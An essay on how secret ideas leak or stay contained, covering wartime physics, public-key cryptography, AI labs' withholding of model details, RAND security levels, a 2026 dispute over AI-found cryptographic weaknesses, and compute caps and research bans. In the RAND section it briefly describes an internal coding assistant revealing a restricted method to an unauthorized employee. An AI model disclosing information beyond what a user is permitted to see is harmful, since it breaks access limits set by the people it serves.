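The lack of new papers also revealed that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work and found that the best-known nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

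### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography is the study of making and breaking codes. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was awkward if they had never met. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. In its best-known form, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message to them, and keeps secret a second key that decodes it.

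In April 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described RSA, a practical public-key encryption system. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product would take far too long if the primes are big enough.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and decodes foreign communications, so it had reason to dislike strong codes that anyone could use. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering society IEEE that discussing work on such codes at international meetings could break arms-export law. By then Diffie and Hellman's paper had been in print for eight months, and MIT's report on RSA had been out for three months. In August *Scientific American* described RSA to a general audience and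 told readers how to request the report.

The warning caused some delay. MIT stopped posting the report for a few months while its lawyers considered the risk, then sent out thousands of copies. Hellman presented two students' work at a conference that October because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than students. The full RSA paper appeared in February 1978.

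That year the government also ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep secret an invention for encrypting data, but withdrew the order within months after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a compromise. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers were free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

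Some researchers took part, and the NSA rarely objected to what they sent. The arrangement had no visible effect on the growth of public-key cryptography. It may have kept a few sensitive details out of print without outsiders knowing, but by 1981 researchers had four years of published work to build on.

Two older secrets lasted much longer, both at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. James Ellis proposed the principle of public-key cryptography there in 1970, and Clifford Cocks found a system equivalent to RSA in 1973. American researchers independently discovered the principle in 1976 and the system in 1977, so GCHQ had exclusive knowledge of the principle for about six years and of the working system for about three and a half. GCHQ told the public about its work only in 1997.

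In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics published it independently in 1990. Very few people knew the secret, and it began before outsiders knew there was anything important to find. A company that tries to keep a machine learning idea secret after its importance is recognized has neither advantage.

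### AI developers start to hold back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and said it would not release the full version yet because people might use it to produce spam or false news. It published the design but withheld the training data and training code. It then released the weights in stages, starting with the smallest version, so that researchers could look for misuse between releases.

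| Date in 2019 | Largest GPT-2 version available from OpenAI | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | OpenAI describes the full model |
| May | 355 million | – |
| June | 355 million | a student in Munich announces a copy of the full model |
| 20 August | 774 million | – |
| 22 August | 774 million | two researchers from Brown University release a copy of the full model |
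| 5 November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI completes the release |

The Munich student, Connor Leahy, planned to publish the copy but changed his mind after discussing the risks with OpenAI and others. The copy was the same size as the original but turned out to be much weaker. Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, the group that tried to replicate GPT-3.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown, published their copy of GPT-2. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and they reported test results similar to the original's. Anyone who wanted a model of that size therefore had to wait only about six months, even though OpenAI held back the original for almost nine.

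OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may not be the reason, since GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. The delay gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. But it could do little to contain the idea, because the paper explained the design and showed that a larger model wrote better.

A company can hide more by delaying the paper itself, because rivals then don't know that the method works. Cottier estimated that OpenAI deliberately delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind deliberately delayed the Gopher paper by about nine. The full intervals between the end of training and publication were about three months longer.

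OpenAI probably gained most of those four months as a lead, since Cottier thought another group would have needed about six months to reach the same point without OpenAI's publications. DeepMind stayed silent for longer but probably hid less, because GPT-3 was already public by the time Gopher finished training, so DeepMind's rivals knew that very large language models were worth building.

Leading companies have since published much less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, gave test results but left out the model's size, design, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. It also hid the reasoning of its o1 model. Both cases fit a 2022 forecast by Cottier, who put a 70% chance on the three leading developers publishing less each year.

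Withholding details makes an idea harder to copy, but perhaps not much harder. Cottier estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings would save an imitator about 8% of its compute (90% interval 1% to 20%), or around $440,000. EleutherAI lost about four weeks because it lacked a suitable dataset and the code to prepare one. These figures are rough, but a well-funded company could easily absorb losses of that size.

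Secrecy can also make it harder for a company to hire good researchers. Cottier thought that companies published so much about GPT-3 and its successors partly because research norms favour openness and partly to attract talented staff. Good researchers want others to be able to check and admire their work, so they may prefer an employer that lets them publish.

Closed models also led other groups to publish more. When Meta released OPT, it said that restricted access was holding back research, and the BLOOM team complained that only a few rich laboratories could fully use such models. DeepSeek, which had no access to OpenAI's methods, later published its R1 paper, and much of what OpenAI had hidden about o1 no longer mattered.

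### RAND's five levels of protection

Companies that want to keep a method secret also have to stop it from leaking. In their 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what this would take. They adapted an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights, drawing on published cases and the judgments of 20 AI and security specialists who attended a workshop in May 2025.

The framework has five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. It doesn't specify which ideas deserve protection. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

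| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's budget | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one amateur working for several days | up to $1,000 | small |
| 2 | one professional working for several weeks | up to $10,000 | small |
| 3 | ten professionals working for months, or a disloyal employee | up to $1 million | noticeable |
| 4 | a state agency using 100 people for a year | up to $10 million | changes how the organisation works |
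| 5 | a leading state using 1,000 people for years | up to $1 billion | changes how the organisation works |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an idea can leak, sorted into nine groups. Some involve software weaknesses, stolen passwords or physical access to equipment. Others involve suppliers, or people who are bribed, are deceived or talk too freely. Weights can also leak in most of these ways, but six apply only to ideas, mainly because a person can pass on an idea by talking about it or letting someone see a screen.

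The specialists worried most about people. They thought even the weakest attackers could use several of the routes, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A newer concern is that the company's own AI tools could leak ideas internally. For example, a coding assistant with access to every project could reveal a restricted method to an unauthorized employee.

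The main defence in the framework is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person and computer has only the parts needed for the job. Suppose 200 people know a method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If only 20 people know the method, the chance of a leak falls to about 18%. If those 20 people only need to keep it secret for three months, the chance falls to about 5%. The 1% is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, but the calculation shows why it helps to tell fewer people and to protect a secret only for as long as it is useful.

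It is hard to limit how many people know a training method because engineers have to know it to use it. Researchers also find new ideas partly by hearing about each other's work, so strict compartmentalization could slow the leader's progress as well as leaks. At security levels 4 and 5, a company might need isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style background checks, separate supply chains, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. It might need the government's help with some of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for model weights.

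They still argue that protecting ideas is "not intractable". Many leaks come from ordinary failures such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, which a company can fix without disrupting research. The measures at the first two levels are close to normal good practice, and leading AI companies may already have many of them. Level 3 adds formal rules about who may see what and measures against disloyal staff, and a company could probably adopt it and still be recognisable as a business. Each level stops some attackers, even if a determined state could still get through.

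This is a fairly convincing argument for better security, but weaker evidence that important ideas will stay secret. The levels rest on expert judgment, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. For level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that one could "plausibly" claim it would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Even perfect security would not prevent independent discovery, which ended GCHQ's lead.

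Reacting late is also a problem because the measures at the top levels can take years to prepare, while some ideas stay valuable for only weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, rivals who never learned a secret that halves training costs would achieve the same saving in other ways within about eight months. A company that starts building a level 4 facility after recognizing an idea's importance would probably finish too late to protect that idea, though the facility could still protect later ones.

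### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In late 2026 the NSA again tried to restrict cryptography research, this time over discoveries that AI models had made about codes. A method for building better models would normally require chips, data and engineers before it became useful, whereas someone who learned of a weakness in a common code might be able to exploit it directly. Such a weakness can also be remedied by switching to a different code.

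Anthropic had published some earlier discoveries freely. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published further results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers.

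In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

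The statement did not mention a pause in research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work at the NSA's request. Its two anonymous sources said that Google had practically stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also says that the government asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company complied.

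According to VandeHei, private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies told officials that they had not broken modern encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

Geo News reports that the NSA was also considering more lasting rules. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography research, and the agency might be the first to see any important finding. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

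The restrictions came too late to hide that the weaknesses exist. The companies also narrowed the search by saying that the new standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are unaffected. That points to the older systems those standards are meant to replace. As with o1, outsiders now know that there is something to find and roughly where to look. The companies can still protect the details, and a pause could delay the next discoveries, at least in their own laboratories.

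### Goldwasser's objection

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports part of this approach. She welcomes cooperation between AI companies and security agencies, and calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Defenders may need time to judge the danger and repair their systems before attackers learn the details.

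Goldwasser objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so a pause also stops defenders from learning which codes are weak. And no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The history of public-key cryptography supports the argument, which doesn't depend on that interest.

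Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's point with approval in their statement, although by most accounts they had already paused their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed more comfortable with government control. On a podcast released the next day, he said the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results, because it has a strong interest in encryption.

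Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese developers are working on the same problems, the pause has used up about two thirds of the American lead. The lead may be longer for this kind of work, as it was for hacking, where recent estimates put it at six or seven months.

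The companies' own discoveries add some support to Soghoian's view. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within the same few months without working together. They have not said whether they found the same ones, so this may not be independent discovery in the strict sense. But if two companies with similar models can make such discoveries, a third with a similar model probably can too.

The proposed rules would also create some of the problems that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect at their highest security levels. AI companies employ experts from many countries, and a clearance requirement could force them to seek exemptions or give the work only to Americans. One of the sources told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

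There is still a reasonable case for a short period of secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new codes by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later, and to finish the most important ones sooner. Keeping the details secret until then would protect them for up to seven months from the date of their statement. Most other organisations will probably take longer to move.

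A competitor 90 days behind could find the same weaknesses well before the switch from the old codes is complete, and part of those 90 days had already passed when the public heard about the weaknesses. But repeating the discovery may take more than an equally capable model, since the companies are also hiding their methods, and turning a weakness into a practical attack could take a lot of compute. Secrecy about the details could therefore protect many systems if their owners use the time to switch, whereas a pause in research would not protect them from anyone who hasn't joined it.

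## Limiting computing power and further research once an idea is public

Secrecy does little once an idea is public, but people still need computing power to use the idea. OpenAI published a paper describing how it had built GPT-3, but the cost of training still kept most groups from matching it for two years or more. A government could therefore limit the compute that anyone may apply to an idea, even after the idea is public.

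A government that limits computing power to contain a public idea would probably have to limit further research too, because the first public version of an idea is rarely the one that needs the least compute. Less than two years after GPT-3, DeepMind's revised scaling law showed how to reach the same prediction error with about a third of the compute. Each such improvement lets people do more with the compute the government still allows.

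### A treaty to cap training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting both computing power and further research worldwide in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. They fear that using current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction, and they want to postpone its creation, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and use benefits or sanctions to draw in other countries.

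The rules for a new training run would depend on its total compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| below 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | approval and monitoring |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |

Scher and colleagues offer these thresholds as examples. Under them, GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed approval, and DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal to train. People could keep using existing models.

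To enforce the thresholds, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a powerful Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at half their top speed, 16 chips would reach the 10²² threshold in about two weeks and the 10²⁴ threshold in about four years. A prohibited run on hidden chips would therefore either take a long time or need a much larger collection of chips, which is easier to find. Inspectors would look for these collections using supply records, data on electricity use, surprise visits and tips from employees.

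The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they do not like this part but consider it necessary, for several reasons:

- *Steady progress.* The compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three.
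- *Sudden progress.* By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could undermine the agreement with little warning.
- *A different kind of AI.* A new approach might need far less compute than today's models, and then no practical limit on chips would contain it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that training runs between the two thresholds used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of prohibited research.

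Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if countries adopted it at once, but admit that further advances in AI would weaken it. Models like o1 already worried them, because these models improve with compute spent on answering as well as on training. AI that could do much of the work of AI research would be a bigger problem. It could find more efficient methods by itself, so governments would have to control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive than controlling training.

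According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself. When Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal in 2025, they acknowledged that governments were not yet worried enough to accept it.

### How long a cap lasts

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability currently takes k times as much compute as the cap allows, and that better methods halve the compute needed every h months. After t months, the model needs k × 2^(−t/h) times the cap. It fits under the cap when that number reaches 1, which happens after:

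t = h × log₂(k)

The table gives the result in months.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 13 | 27 |
| 8 months | 8 | 27 | 53 |
| 16 months | 16 | 53 | 106 |

Making a cap on computing power ten times stricter adds the same number of months of delay however strict it already is, and each further tightening hurts ordinary users more. Slowing research multiplies the whole delay. If a government could halve the speed at which methods improve, a tenfold cap would last 53 months instead of 27, even if the original idea was already widely known.

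If h is eight months, the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have held back a model like R1 for 16 months and one like GPT-5, which used perhaps 66 times the ceiling, for four years. But an average rate can be badly wrong for a particular ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months on about an eleventh of the compute. By the formula, that saving should have taken 28 months. Moonshot may have learned from stronger models' answers, but the first model to show a new ability probably also uses more compute than it needs, because its developers care more about achieving the ability than about saving compute. A government that calculates k from that first model will overestimate how long its cap will last.

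### Is eight months still right?

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a fairly similar figure. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, relating each model's training compute to the length of the tasks it can complete, and estimates that methods become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 6.6 months, and a tenfold cap holds for 22 months.

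Both figures cover years when developers kept training larger models. A cap on computing power would prevent that, and some of the gains might never appear. Ho and colleagues' estimates add up to a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They thought other known innovations would add less than another tenfold, making the total at small scale less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to ideas that help more as training compute grows, above all the transformer.

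A 100-fold gain over eleven years means the compute needed halves about every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold cap would last five and a half years. That estimate is too optimistic for the MIRI proposal, whose ceiling is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Developers training at that scale would keep much of the transformer's advantage and lose only the added benefit of training with ever more compute.

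*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how one could measure that loss. Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own software while the supply of chips stayed fixed, but a cap on compute raises the same issue. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with its 2025 compute budget, the old methods would have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the new methods would have been 2.5 times as efficient.

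In the formula, the smaller gain raises h from about seven months to nine, so a tenfold cap lasts 30 months instead of 23. Davidson also expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and budgets don't grow much in that time. Gundlach and colleagues' finding therefore lengthens the estimate, but perhaps by months rather than years for a cap as high as 10²⁴ FLOP. It would lengthen the estimate more for a much lower cap.

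Recent data from OpenAI point the other way. The company published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This is a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, measured before reinforcement learning or other later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

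If h had shrunk by the same factor, from eight months to just over one, a tenfold cap would last less than four months. There are reasons to think the true effect is smaller. More compute also lowers the loss, and a cap would stop that part of the improvement. The speed-up was less pronounced at Anthropic, and METR found no matching break in two broad capability indexes, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even for OpenAI, METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

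OpenAI may also have been making up for its own earlier delays. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a lot of spare computing capacity at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace of progress. The loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, about twice the earlier rate.

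gw's explanation fits the timing, but it does not rule out a lasting acceleration, and less than a year of data cannot settle the matter. A value of h between four and ten months seems a reasonable range for now. A tenfold cap would then hold for somewhere between one and three years.

### What it takes to find a new idea

A cap on compute might slow research even without a ban, because experiments need compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett, who also helped write the treaty proposal, listed 36 pretraining techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each technique, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted how much hardware the researchers had. The table gives some examples. A TFLOP/s is a trillion operations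 per second, and one H100 provides about 1,000 of them.

| Technique | Purpose | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits rare words into fragments | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW | adjusts the weights during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| Transformer | compares all words in a text directly | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | keeps numbers inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
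| FlashAttention | calculates attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | divides a large training job among many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

All of these except ZeRO would fit in a facility too small for the treaty's inspectors to monitor. Running at half speed, 16 H100s could repeat every experiment in the transformer paper in under an hour and a half, and those for FlashAttention in less than a day. Testing ZeRO took almost no arithmetic but required hundreds of chips at once. A quarter of the 36 techniques likewise used negligible compute in total. Most of them are faster ways to get a mathematically identical result, so researchers only had to check the speed, without training a whole model.

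Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under various compute caps. Limiting either each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 or each group to eight H100s would have ruled out about half. If all the techniques were equally useful and nobody had found a way to develop the missing half within the cap, h would have doubled from eight months to 16. In practice, researchers would have tried to adapt by running smaller experiments, abandoning weak ideas sooner, or using their chips for longer. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the search for better methods dramatically.

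The evidence is incomplete and could make caps look weaker or stronger than they are. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and other groups often use far more compute later to show that a technique still works in large models. A cap might therefore allow a discovery but prevent anyone from learning how valuable it is. The study also leaves out closed models and methods used after pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1 and R1, which may need less compute to develop. TinyZero reproduced R1-Zero's behaviour on a number puzzle for less than $30, though finding the original recipe certainly cost much more.

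Caps may become more effective as research gets more expensive. The compute used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, while performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median new technique in 2028, among those that need more than negligible compute, will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s to develop. The treaty's ceiling would then stop about half of these projects outright.

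*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes a closer link between compute and ideas than Barnett found. In its model, spending on compute also drives improvements in methods, so if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that models can complete would also grow half as fast. It is hard to tell from the data which view is right, because compute and research have grown together throughout the period studied and no government has yet held compute down for years.

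### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect lets more groups reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every group get more from the compute it has. The richest developers benefit too, so they usually reach a new ability first, which gives everyone else some time to study it and prepare before it becomes cheap.

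A cap would shorten that period of warning. At half their peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s costs a little over $1 million, so a modest start-up could afford to train up to the same limit as the largest companies. When better methods made a dangerous ability achievable under the cap, hundreds of groups could afford to train the model straight away. The treaty's approval system is meant to deal with this by requiring permission for training at that size, but this only helps if the inspectors already know which abilities to look for.

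Export controls on chips are a milder measure that the United States already uses against China. They restrict only one country's compute, so they can preserve the warning period. They don't stop the rival from learning others' ideas or developing its own. Barnett thinks the chips already in rival countries are probably enough for the kind of research in the study. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 techniques listed for DeepSeek-V3, though that share may be inflated because companies tend to cite their own work.

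Export controls can still make it harder to build a matching system. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and its methods improve 3.5-fold a year. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches the leader's present level in ten and a half months. If export controls cut that growth to twofold, it takes about 14 months, and the gap in compute widens for the next round. The extra four months are useful if the leader has a plan for them. A worldwide cap could delay the follower much longer, because it would stop the follower's compute from growing at all.

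### Limiting performance instead of compute

A compute cap becomes less effective over time because it limits the computing power developers use, not the capabilities of the models they build. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers track pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in response.

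Such a limit would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient. A company that found a better method would reach the limit sooner and at lower cost, and regulators would not need to know the method. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred loss to compute for this reason, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

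The main drawback of limiting pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of ability and GPT-4o only 127, Lorica reports. Most of that improvement probably came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss in September 2024 would hardly have affected o1, because its developers had found a way to improve models after pretraining. Anthropic also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and would use the delay to find better ways to train.

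*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much models would keep improving if their loss stopped falling. Ivanov measured the base model's loss for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted an equation to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. So about 52% of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

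If closed models behave the same way, a strict limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, so progress that now takes a year would take up to 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if companies moved all their researchers to the methods that the limit still allowed. Developers could also evade the limit. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss but could still be very capable, and a company under pressure might find a subtler trick.

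### The case against restricting research

Critics can point out that the research is easy to hide. The original transformer experiments used eight graphics processors, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. A treaty inspector could not distinguish a laboratory running them from any other small laboratory. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would watch people as well as chips, and that few people have the necessary skills. Anyone who wanted to profit from a secret method would also have to use it in a larger training run, where inspectors could spot it.

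This reply is most convincing for ideas that are useful only at large scale, and less so for methods such as R1-Zero's, which thousands of people could try on rented hardware within days. It also depends on research needing many skilled people. If AI systems can do most of the work, a handful of employees may be enough, and interviewing researchers would reveal much less. Scher and colleagues accept that such systems would require tighter controls, which is one of their reasons for wanting an agreement before anyone builds them.

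The ban would also be hard to define. Scher and colleagues want to exempt safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars and keep the restrictions as small as possible. But the transformer began as a translation program, and the field took years to see how much else it could do. An official who had to classify it in 2017 could reasonably have approved it as a narrow tool. Byte-pair encoding, which translation researchers developed to deal with rare words, would have been similarly hard to classify.

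A list of approved methods avoids some of this trouble, because inspectors would only have to notice that a method was missing from the list. It would also stop a good deal of harmless work, at least between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and restrictions on projects below the monitored threshold would still depend on the legal definition. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", though they hope for negligible damage to other fields. A ban broad enough to catch ideas like the transformer would cover much of machine learning, including some work on safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both better behaved and more useful.

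A partial ban could still be worthwhile. If it prevented only half of the improvement in efficiency, h would double, and so would the time that a cap lasts. To achieve this, a government would mainly have to stop large companies, which are easy to find, from employing thousands of people to look for better methods, and it wouldn't have to catch every clever student.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object to the aim itself and argue against relying on nonproliferation, which means limiting who has a technology. They think it is very hard to enforce for AI because so many people already know how to build capable models. They also think it makes society more fragile, since a few powerful organisations become single points of failure and everyone else has less reason to build defences. They would rather strengthen defences so that society can cope when dangerous abilities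 spread.

Scher and colleagues agree that better defences are desirable but doubt they would be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage until people had repaired all the important systems. The disagreement here is mostly about how bad the worst outcome could be. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% will accept major sacrifices for a few years' delay that someone who expects AI to cause serious but ordinary accidents would reject.

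Barnett acknowledges that slower research would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, but they would go without better ones that might have helped medicine or science, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is too difficult for a short pause to be safe.

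A cap works only if nearly everyone accepts it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country might need a couple of years. The treaty leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly broke it could quickly start a large training run. Destroying the chips would give other countries a decade or more to respond, but would also end most of the useful work AI now does. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors and the threat of enforcement.
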